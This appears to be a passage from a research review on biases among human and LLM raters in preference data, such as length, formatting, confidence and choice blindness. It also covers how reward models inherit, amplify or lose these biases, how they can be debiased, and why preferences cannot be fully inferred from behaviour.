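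In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts to compare pairs of answers on subjects they knew. The experts had degrees and experience in one of seven fields, including biology, economics and law, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' written justifications with 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers by WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that could search the web.

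The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 justifications and the crowdworkers in 20. The experts gave completeness as the deciding factor in 12 justifications and the crowdworkers in 6. The crowdworkers were more likely to say they had chosen an answer for its conciseness or specific details. Xu and colleagues suggest that people without training can judge these qualities more easily than accuracy or completeness.

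The comparison is imperfect because the two groups judged different questions, and the experts' justifications were about three times as long, which left more room to mention any given reason. It is also odd that these lay raters valued conciseness, since lay raters elsewhere tend to choose the longer answer. They may call an answer concise if it gets to the point, even if it is the longer one, or their stated reasons may differ from their actual ones.

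A preference for complete answers can also look like a length bias. The lawyers in JudgmentBench were experts in their field, yet many of their choices changed when the weaker document became the longer one. Expertise evidently doesn't remove the preference for longer answers, though it may give raters better reasons for it. Hosking attributed the researchers' own care to their stake in the study, so expertise isn't always what makes a checker careful.

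More recent comparisons of experts and lay raters concern emotional support instead of length. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined whether replies showed an understanding of the other person's feelings and experiences. In one dataset, crowdworkers saw strong signs of this understanding in 50% of conversations and experts in 20%. Lay raters seem to have given credit for wording that experts found weak.

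Experts also appear to share a clearer standard than lay raters do. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports agreement of 0.80 among experts and 0.27 among lay raters on how soothing a reply was. The two figures are different statistics, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The standard experts share also may not be the one that matters to the person seeking comfort.

### Settling for good enough

Satisficing means stopping at a judgement that seems good enough instead of doing all the work the task requires. A rater might read the first answer, find nothing wrong with it and choose it without reading the second as carefully. The order of the answers would then affect the choice, and Ghafouri and colleagues propose random ordering as a test for satisficing.

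The results of such tests vary. The mouse-tracking participants favoured neither the first nor the second answer, the experts in *Style Over Substance* leaned towards the second, and some of Arena's voters leaned towards the one on the left. But the test can't detect every kind of satisficing, because a rater who skims both answers and picks the longer one will make the same choice in either order.

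Raters who decide quickly might also decide differently the next time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The paper tested its models only on pairs where one answer had seemed "much better", because judgements of "slightly better" were too inconsistent.

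Suppose a rater makes the same choice between A and B twice, picking A with probability p each time, independently. Both choices are A or both are B with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 68% when p is 80% (or 20%). A rater with a steady 80% preference would therefore reverse about one choice in three on a second attempt.

Two raters who both pick A 80% of the time would also agree with each other 68% of the time, so disagreement between raters doesn't prove that they want different things. If they pick A with probabilities p and q, they agree with each other less often than they agree with themselves, on average, when judging the same pair twice. The gap is exactly (p − q)², which is only 4 percentage points for raters at 80% and 60%.

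Raters with identical but unsteady preferences could therefore produce agreement rates as low as those for InstructGPT and Anthropic's data. To show that people differed in taste, researchers would need repeated judgements from the same raters on the same task. Some people may remember their first choice after three days, which would make them look steadier than they are.

### When inconsistent raters change the result

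Random inconsistency would mostly cancel out over many judgements, but Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency that was associated with a particular kind of judgement. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

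The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The labels in a safety dataset can therefore depend on whether its developers keep these raters.

The remaining raters may not have been more accurate. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a strict rater may look careful only because the scale ends at 100. Removing the same number of raters at random would also change some majorities, particularly if few people had rated each request. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models.

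Developers can't easily predict who will be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained almost none of the differences between raters. Inconsistency was also common in PRISM, where the median rater gave clearly different scores to more than half of their closely matching pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention, the simplest explanation, does not fully account for raters' inconsistency. Raters who had passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and their inconsistency depended on the wording and the subject. The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to identical answers. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real view of the matter and 14 to the rater weighing different considerations each time. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer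 about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

They attributed only four cases to problems with the task itself. In one, a rater gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that merely repeated the user's message, and had probably not read it carefully the first time. But they classified the cases using the answers and scores, not what the raters said they were thinking. The rater who gave one greeting three very different scores may have had no view of it, or may have moved the slider without much thought.

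### Whether raters notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when they are told they chose the answer they had rejected, as one might expect if their preferences are clear. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, participants saw a new page with one answer, a statement that they had selected it as the better one, and a question asking why. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

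Participants pointed out the swap in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. Some defended the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then showed them the other photograph, and people explained why they found that face more attractive. They noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of cases.

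Participants didn't report 91% of the swaps, but they may have noticed some of these. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote in the justification that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected. By the end, 40% of participants had shown some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation afterwards although they had never objected during the task. Some may have assumed that the website had made an error. Other participants justified their original choice without mentioning a swap.

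The experiment also doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The swap came after the choice, when participants could no longer see the two answers side by side. A person can choose the better of two unfamiliar texts for a good reason and soon forget which was which.

The result adds to the doubt about the reasons that raters write down. If people can fluently explain a choice they never made, their explanations of real choices are weak evidence of what led to them. This applies to what crowdworkers told WebGPT's developers about valuing conciseness, and to the written justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference. To find out whether length influenced a rater, researchers will learn more by changing the length and seeing whether the choice changes than by asking the rater.

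## What reward models keep, enlarge and lose of their raters

A reward model learns from raters' choices but doesn't necessarily copy their biases at the same strength. Researchers can test this by changing a single cue in an answer and comparing how people and reward models respond. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

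### One cue at a time

The comparison needs counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one cue. GPT-4o wrote an answer and then rewrote it to add the cue, for example by making it longer. Rewriting can have side effects, such as smoothing a clumsy sentence. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to remove the cue, and compared the two rewrites. Both had been through the same kind of editing, so the side effects should mostly cancel out.

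Each cue had 100 pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the cues, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of language technology. Four reward models, all trained on a public dataset called Skywork, scored the same pairs.

On lists, people and reward models both favoured the more structured version about 89.5% of the time, and they disagreed on 12.6% of pairs. Some of that agreement is expected by chance, since two judges who each picked the structured version at random 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

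People and the reward models differed much more on length and jargon. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time and the reward models 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The longer versions were meant to add words without adding content, so the result for length is compatible with the evidence that raters choose longer answers. It fits the idea that raters like long answers largely for what the extra words contain.

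The reward models also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from people's on more than half of the vagueness pairs. In the published example, the vague version is a series of labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose. If many pairs differed in this way, the models' apparent preference for vagueness was partly a preference for structure.

Reward models can resemble people on average and still choose differently on individual pairs. The reward models chose the more sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of those pairs.

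Across all five cues, the average correlation between having more of a cue and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. On average, then, people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of a cue, while the reward models were more likely to choose it. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the cues as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their signs.

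### How a slight imbalance becomes a rule

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

A reward model can learn raters' mild preference for lists accurately and still favor lists close to 100% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.5% preference for lists corresponds to a score difference of 0.64. If a reward model learns exactly that and adds 0.64 points for a list, the list scores higher in every counterfactual pair, where nothing else differs. A system that always keeps the highest-scoring answer would therefore choose the list every time. The raters would choose prose in about a third of such pairs, and a majority vote of three would pick the list only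 72.5% of the time.

This sharpening can explain part of the size of the +0.36, because the calculation uses only which answer scored higher. It can't explain why people and reward models lean in opposite directions.

The reward models chose the answer with more jargon about half the time, so on average they seem to have learned no consistent bonus for jargon. They also lacked people's dislike of it, which they could hardly have learned from data where jargon won slightly more often than it lost. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon in ordinary answers comes mixed with other features, while in the rewritten answers it stands out. For instance, a technical answer may win because it is more complete, and its jargon then becomes associated with winning.

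The training labels also weren't all human. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), about 93% of the pairs its developers first gathered came from Magpie, a collection of model-generated data. They then cut the total from 378,000 pairs to about 80,000, partly by filtering Magpie. *RM-R1* (2025) lists only 7,221 of the dataset's pairs as coming from HelpSteer2, its main source of human ratings. So when these reward models differ from people, they may be accurately reproducing labels that didn't come from people.

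Some patterns in the data don't come from any judge's preferences. *RM-R1* found that in one Magpie source, which made up about 30% of the Skywork data, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker that the chosen answers lacked. A reward model could get all of those pairs right from the marker alone.

A reward model also inherits tendencies from the language model it is built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model rated versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model rated versions of "Freedom" highest. Raters can't be the source of this difference, because both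 models learned from the same raters. Christian and colleagues found similar differences across ten reward models, and again when they trained their own on identical data.

### How little data it takes

Very few pairs can create a format bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues took a dataset with labels from GPT-4 and removed the answers that used the format they were studying. They then added pairs in which the formatted answer always beat an otherwise identical plain one. These are the shares of test pairs in which the resulting reward model favoured the format:

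| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. At a minute per comparison, one rater could make that many choices in a working day.

These percentages understate the influence of the added data. A pair in which neither answer has a list doesn't directly train the reward model to score lists higher or lower. Zhang and colleagues had removed the other pairs with lists, so only the added pairs could do this directly, and their preferences all went in the same direction. In ordinary data, where raters sometimes prefer the answer with a list and sometimes the one without, 500 one-sided pairs would probably matter less. The experiment is a better guide to rare cues, where a few raters with a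 consistent habit could supply most of the evidence.

### Finding preferences nobody thought to look for

All of these tests begin with a researcher's guess about which cues matter. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that finds the cues from the data. For each pair of answers, the method converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few features at a time, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, about four of which apply to a typical pair.

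A language model names each feature after reading pairs of answers in which that feature is strong, and a second model checks whether the name fits other pairs. The method uses the raters' choices only after this step, in a logistic regression that estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the difference in length is held constant.

On average across seven datasets, these features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. They also matched 60.4% of the reasons that raters wrote in one dataset, compared with 33.3% for features that did not apply to the pair. Written reasons are unreliable evidence, but this result suggests that they contain some information.

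The datasets differ widely in what their raters reward. These are some of the estimated changes in win rate, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
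| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Chatbot Arena's voters marked down refusals, often choosing an unsafe answer instead, while Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred answers that refused to help with violence or crime. Reddit and Chatbot Arena users favored answers with flippant jokes, but Anthropic's crowdworkers disfavored them. Developers often combine such datasets, so the resulting reward model averages the raters' conflicting preferences.

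A dataset can reveal a preference only if its answers differ in the relevant way, so when a preference doesn't show up, the raters may have had no chance to express it. Movva and colleagues call these differences measurable preferences, and they call the ones that predict raters' choices expressed preferences. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice.

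The figure for sustainability probably reflects raters' dislike of digressions rather than hostility to environmentalism. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, and 75% of the raters in Community Alignment placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability when someone asks about it.

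Averaging across raters can also erase a minority's preferences. Raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score for all raters, so it treats that group's choices as noise around the majority's preference.

The method's features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so the results can't show how much raters valued correctness.

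### Teaching a reward model to dislike a cue

Developers who know about a bias can try to train it away. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a particular cue, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per cue. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The changes for each cue, in percentage points, were uneven:

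| Cue | How often reward models chose it | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the results for vagueness and jargon improved by clearly more than chance would explain. The new pairs always label the response with the cue as worse, whether or not people like the cue. This restored the dislike of jargon that was missing from the original data, but it also weakened a preference for structure that people and reward models shared. The training data still includes the raters' original choices, but the researchers chose the new labels for each cue.

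Movva and colleagues overruled raters more selectively. They reversed up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes in which the voter had most clearly preferred compliance to a refusal, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no measurable loss in its other abilities. The new model is safer, but by design it does not reflect what the voters chose on those requests.

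### When the correction goes too far

Some developers have already corrected for length, and a few recent reward models now have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average) and a padded version of the correct solution (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one just as often when the correct one is padded. An older model picked the correct solution more often when it was padded, while several newer ones picked it less often.

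Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' penalty on long answers to developers who had curated the data to remove a preference for them. Someone who studied only these models might instead conclude that their raters were impatient. Penalizing padding is consistent with human preferences, since the participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study disliked it too, but the penalty is a flaw in these models because it can outweigh correctness.

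By contrast, the reward models still favor confident wording. The five models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of some uncertainty. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged.

Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the models. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers, subtracted the average over direct ones, and removed the resulting direction from that activity before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, the models tended to score direct answers higher on questions they could get right and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. So the models already contained some information about their own reliability, which the bias had obscured.

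The same technique worked for length but failed for sycophancy. It could not make the reward models agree less with users' wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with correct ones or causing other problems. In these models, the preference for agreement seems hard to separate from the signals used to identify good answers.

A crude correction for length causes a similar problem. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, subtracted a fixed penalty per character from one reward model's scores. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the shorter answer was better, but fell from 95.1% to 93.5% where the longer one was. The penalty counteracts the raters' habit of choosing long answers, but it also removes some of their good reasons for choosing them. Their own method, which fixes the activity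 of under 2% of the network's neurons at typical values, avoided the loss where the longer answer was better (95.3%) but barely improved accuracy where the shorter one was (78.0%).

Reward models can retain information about raters' preferences that their scores don't fully reflect. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on Arena votes where style conflicted with the voter's choice. The models predicted only 20–51% of these choices, though low accuracy is unsurprising on pairs selected for that conflict. Changing only the final layer's weights raised one model's accuracy from 20.3% to 56.1% and another's from 22.9% to 39.7%. The earlier layers must therefore have held information about what these voters valued that was given too little weight in the final score.

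### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small language model against a reward model while subtracting points for length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed about the same after training.

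Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Correcting for the raters' preference for length therefore increased the effect of their preference for confidence. Part of the loss of accuracy may have a simpler cause, since a shorter answer leaves less space to work something out.

A developer may not notice that a correction has replaced one bias with another. The usual test compares reward scores on a fixed set of answers, but what a policy learns to write also depends on the reference model. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no measure based only on the fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overshoots, even if the true quality of every answer is known. It surveys 30 published corrections and finds none with enough reported evidence to rule out these failures.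 Developers would need to examine the trained policy's own answers and measure several cues at once.

Correcting for length can also increase formatting. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tested an existing length correction at its published strength. Answers fell to 138 tokens, while the share with formatting rose from 58% in the reference model to 70%.

### A separate bias for each rater

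Ferrara and colleagues' own method tries to separate the raters' bias from the quality of the answers. It extends direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, by giving each rater a number θ for how much that rater favours a chosen cue:

log-odds(rater k picks A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + θₖd

For length, d is 1 if only A counts as long, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The method estimates the scores and the θs together, and the policy learns only from the scores. A long answer's win therefore affects the policy less when the rater favours long answers than when the rater dislikes them.

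We can't tell from raters' choices how much of a shared preference is bias. Suppose that, between two answers that differ only in length, one rater chooses the longer with log-odds of 1.0 and another with log-odds of 0.2. Length may have no merit, in which case their biases are 1.0 and 0.2, or it may deserve 0.6, in which case their biases are 0.4 and −0.4. Both explanations predict every choice equally well. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, if the raters' comparisons overlap enough, their choices determine the differences between their biases, here 0.8, but not the average.

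In a test with 60 simulated raters whose biases were known, the estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 to 0.98. The method also removed 81–95% of the shift that ordinary training had produced in the policy. With 227 real raters, the longer answer won about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the shorter one. Ordinary training made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and the method removed about half of that increase.

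Nobody knows whether half was the right amount, because some of the longer answers deserved to win. By default, the method leaves the policy favouring the cue about as much as the reference model did, but a developer can set a different target. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of target normative. They suggest that a small set of judgements from raters known to be unbiased could set the average instead, but someone would first have to decide how much an unbiased rater should favour long answers.

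## Why one bias fits several accounts of the rater

How much an unbiased rater should favour long answers depends on why raters favour them, but raters with different reasons can make exactly the same choices.

### Three raters with the same choices

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each compare the same 200 pairs of answers. Each pair contains one correct answer and one wrong one, and the longer answer is correct in half the pairs. All three raters pick the longer answer in the same 150 pairs.

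Ana values thoroughness. She wants the background and the exceptions, and longer answers usually have more of both. Ben cares only about accuracy, but he rarely checks facts, and he takes length as a sign that an answer is right. Carla has no strong view of her own. Her employer instructs her in its guidelines to reward detail, and she does.

Ana, Ben and Carla's preference pairs are identical, so a reward model would learn the same thing from each of them. But the developer may want to keep Ana's preference, correct Ben's, and reread the guidelines in Carla's case.

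Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the three explanations. A developer might start by giving each explanation a probability of one third. All three predict that the rater will pick the longer answer 75% of the time, so no choice favours one over another, and the probabilities would still be one third after a million choices.

Marking the old choices against an answer key doesn't show why the raters made them either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias in LLM judges as their accuracy when the longer answer is better minus their accuracy when the shorter one is. If Ana, Ben and Carla each picked the longer answer 75% of the time whether or not it was correct, their accuracy was 75% when the longer answer was correct and 25% when the shorter one was. All three therefore have a length bias of 50 percentage points, even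 if their reasons differ.

Real data can also fit several accounts of the rater. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) checked preferences between answers to clinical cases against a scoring guide. The preferred answers were longer and did worse on the parts of the guide that matter most for safety. This is a good reason not to use preference as a measure of safety. But the same result could come from a judge who likes thoroughness, one who mistakes length for safety, or one whose instructions reward detail.

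### What would tell them apart

To tell the three raters apart, a researcher has to change something and ask them to choose again.

One option is to give them the answer key before they choose. Ben should then pick the correct answer every time, and his share of longer answers should fall from 75% to 50%. Ana and Carla were not choosing for accuracy, so their choices should change less. Ana would probably still give up a thorough answer if she learned it was badly wrong, so the test works best when the errors are small.

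Many tasks have no answer key. Yang and colleagues explain that court decisions can't serve as one for legal briefs, since a strong brief may lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences. This is partly why they had a model write documents at three intended levels of quality for JudgmentBench.

Giving the raters more time should also move Ben towards the correct answers, but only if he skipped the checks for lack of time. If he can't recognise the errors or doesn't want to look for them, he will keep choosing as before, and the researcher may mistake him for Ana.

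New guidelines under which detail doesn't count should change Carla's choices. Ana might follow them too, so it would be better to ask each rater which answer they would want for themselves. Repeating the comparisons would not reveal how Carla reads "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives consistent answers to a question the researchers did not mean to ask. They suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria.

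Padding adds words but no information, so it should distinguish Ana from Ben. Ana gains nothing from it, but Ben may still prefer the padded version if he doesn't read closely. Carla's choice depends on whether she looks for actual detail or judges detail by length.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether five LLM judges preferred padded answers, and whether they preferred complete answers to shortened ones. A judge that only likes length and a judge that values content would both pick the complete answer, so only the padding test could distinguish them. Three judges favoured the padded answers, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. A Claude model slightly disfavoured them, at −0.12. These four judges all picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Most people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study also rejected padding, as Ana would.

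Researchers can also ask people what they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with their ratings of 29,347 answers. Participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, while those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Some people therefore seem to have a lasting preference about length, as Ana does. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also notes that users sometimes ask for a long answer.

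Participants' general priorities were much less informative. Their rankings of seven qualities, including factuality and helpfulness, did not predict how much weight they gave to length. Ben could sincerely say that accuracy matters most to him without revealing that he judges accuracy by length. The estimates for individuals were also poor, because the typical participant had only six conversations. Knowing more about a person improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone improved them by 1.11 points.

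### When the raters are a crowd

A developer who pools single choices from many people may be unable to tell even that their tastes differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences in a varied group requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices.

If half the raters always prefer the longer answer and half always prefer the shorter one, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. Asking each person to rank a short, a medium and a long answer would distinguish the two cases, because nobody in the divided group would put the medium answer first, while a third of people choosing at random would.

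Rankings can therefore show that people want different things, but they would not distinguish Ana, Ben and Carla from one another, because all three would tend to rank the long answer first.

### Why behaviour does not divide into goals and errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this difficulty is general. Behaviour alone can't show what people want, even to an observer who knows what they would do in every situation.

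The proof describes a person by two things. The reward R says how good each action is for them in each situation. The planner p is the process that turns this reward into behaviour π, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the behaviour π and has to infer the planner p and the reward R. But any reward is compatible with π, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output π. For example, Ana could pick long answers by reflex, whatever she wants.

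Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, but here that doesn't work. The Bradley–Terry model can show why. In their statistical review of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model differences between raters, which gives each one a rationality parameter. Call it b:

P(longer chosen) = σ(b × (r(longer) − r(shorter)))

If b is 1 and Ana values the longer answer 1.1 points more, she picks it 75% of the time. If both signs are reversed, Ana values the longer answer 1.1 points less and b is −1, so she tends to pick whichever answer she likes less. The product is still 1.1 and she still picks the longer answer 75% of the time, so we can't distinguish the two accounts however many comparisons we collect.

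The reversed account is absurd, but it is hardly more complicated, since it adds only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same holds for any planner and reward. If complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account, then an account of what someone wants is about as simple as one in which they want the exact opposite.

Other absurd accounts are among the simplest, because they require little more than a description of the behaviour. One is that Ben wants nothing and acts by reflex. Another is that he wants to do exactly what he does, and does it perfectly. The realistic account has to specify how much length sways him, on which subjects, and when he bothers to check. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts are therefore more complex than the absurd ones, though they don't prove this part. Counting a program's running time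 as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

The result also applies to the tests with Ana, Ben and Carla. When Ben gets the answer key, he switches to the correct answers. He may have been mistaken before, but everything he does also fits a preference for long answers when he has no key and correct ones when he has it. To conclude that he was mistaken, we have to assume that his better-informed choices are a better guide to what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because observation alone can't supply it. Anyone who defines rater bias as a preference that the rater would drop after checking is already making this assumption.

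People make such assumptions about each other all the time. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to have better cards. Or she may want him to win, to flatter him, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her goals in these two cases are opposite. We could find out which is true by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, much as an answer key would help us understand Ben.

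In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how far people's behaviour can depart from the standard models of choice before an observer using those models draws false conclusions about what people want.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

We can infer a person's preferences and biases at the same time if we make some assumptions about how people make mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) lists possible combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is given the person's choices.

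In one example, a simulated person eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The method puts the probability that this person prefers the café at 0.59, even though they ate there less often, because it allows for people who set out for the café and give in to temptation when they pass the donut shop. Human judges reason in a similar way. When 120 people saw someone who had often gone to the café end up at the donut shop, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

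The same approach could work for raters. Suppose a developer gives each of the three explanations a probability of one third, then provides an answer key and sees the rater choose a long answer that the key marks as wrong. Assume that Ana and Carla would do this 75% of the time and Ben 5%. The probability that the rater is like Ben falls to

0.05 / (0.75 + 0.05 + 0.75) ≈ 0.03

and the other two rise to about 0.48 each. This one choice is more informative than a million ordinary comparisons. But the calculation considers only the explanations on the list. The rater may have distrusted the key, or been too tired to read it, as in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strained raters. The formula would still divide all the probability among Ana, Ben and Carla.

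In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases from data instead of listing them. They simulated 12 kinds of agent that moved around a grid towards rewards, some of them shortsighted, overconfident or erratic. A neural network learned how the agents turned goals into moves. The researchers still had to assume something, so they tried assuming either that the agents were nearly rational or that the agents' goals were already known in some of the tasks.

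They then measured how much of the possible reward one could obtain by pursuing the inferred goals:

| Method | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agents are perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assume they are rational with random errors | 80% |
| Learn the bias, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learn the bias from tasks with known goals | 90% |

Learning the biases helped, but the neural network was imprecise. For perfectly rational agents, an exact calculation yielded 98% of the reward, and the learned methods yielded about 87%.

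When the network learned goals and biases together without first assuming that the agents were nearly rational, it predicted their moves better than before. For perfectly rational agents, its accuracy rose from 64% to 72%. Yet pursuing the goals it inferred earned only about 3% of the possible reward. A reward model that predicts raters' choices very well could likewise misrepresent what they want.

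A developer could make raters' goal known by paying them for correct answers to questions with an answer key. This would show how much length sways them when they are aiming for accuracy. To apply the result to questions without a key, the developer would have to assume that length sways raters equally there. That may be false, because length might be a better sign of quality in a travel plan than in an answer giving a date of birth.

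### When mistakes are informative

Biased choices can reveal more about people's goals than rational ones. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan give the example of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges the same way whether or not they care about speed, but a shortsighted driver pulls out to overtake only if they care a lot about speed, so their choice reveals the preference.

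In the simulation, the driver had one of four goals. The route provided about half of the information needed to identify the goal when the driver planned three steps ahead, and almost none when the driver planned seven steps ahead.

If a rater always picks the better of two answers, we can tell from their choices which one is better, but not by how much. If they pick it 75% of the time and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, we can also tell the size of the difference.

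But the observer has to know what kind of bias it is. Chan and colleagues found that treating systematically biased agents as merely noisy could lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Ordinary reward modelling also treats raters as merely noisy. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough, even without its exact strength. These results come from simulations, where the researchers could check their inferences against the agents' known goals. That check isn't available with real raters.

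### Preferences that no person expressed

LLM judges, rather than people, labeled some preference pairs, including many in the Skywork dataset. A preference for length in such data may not reflect human preferences at all.

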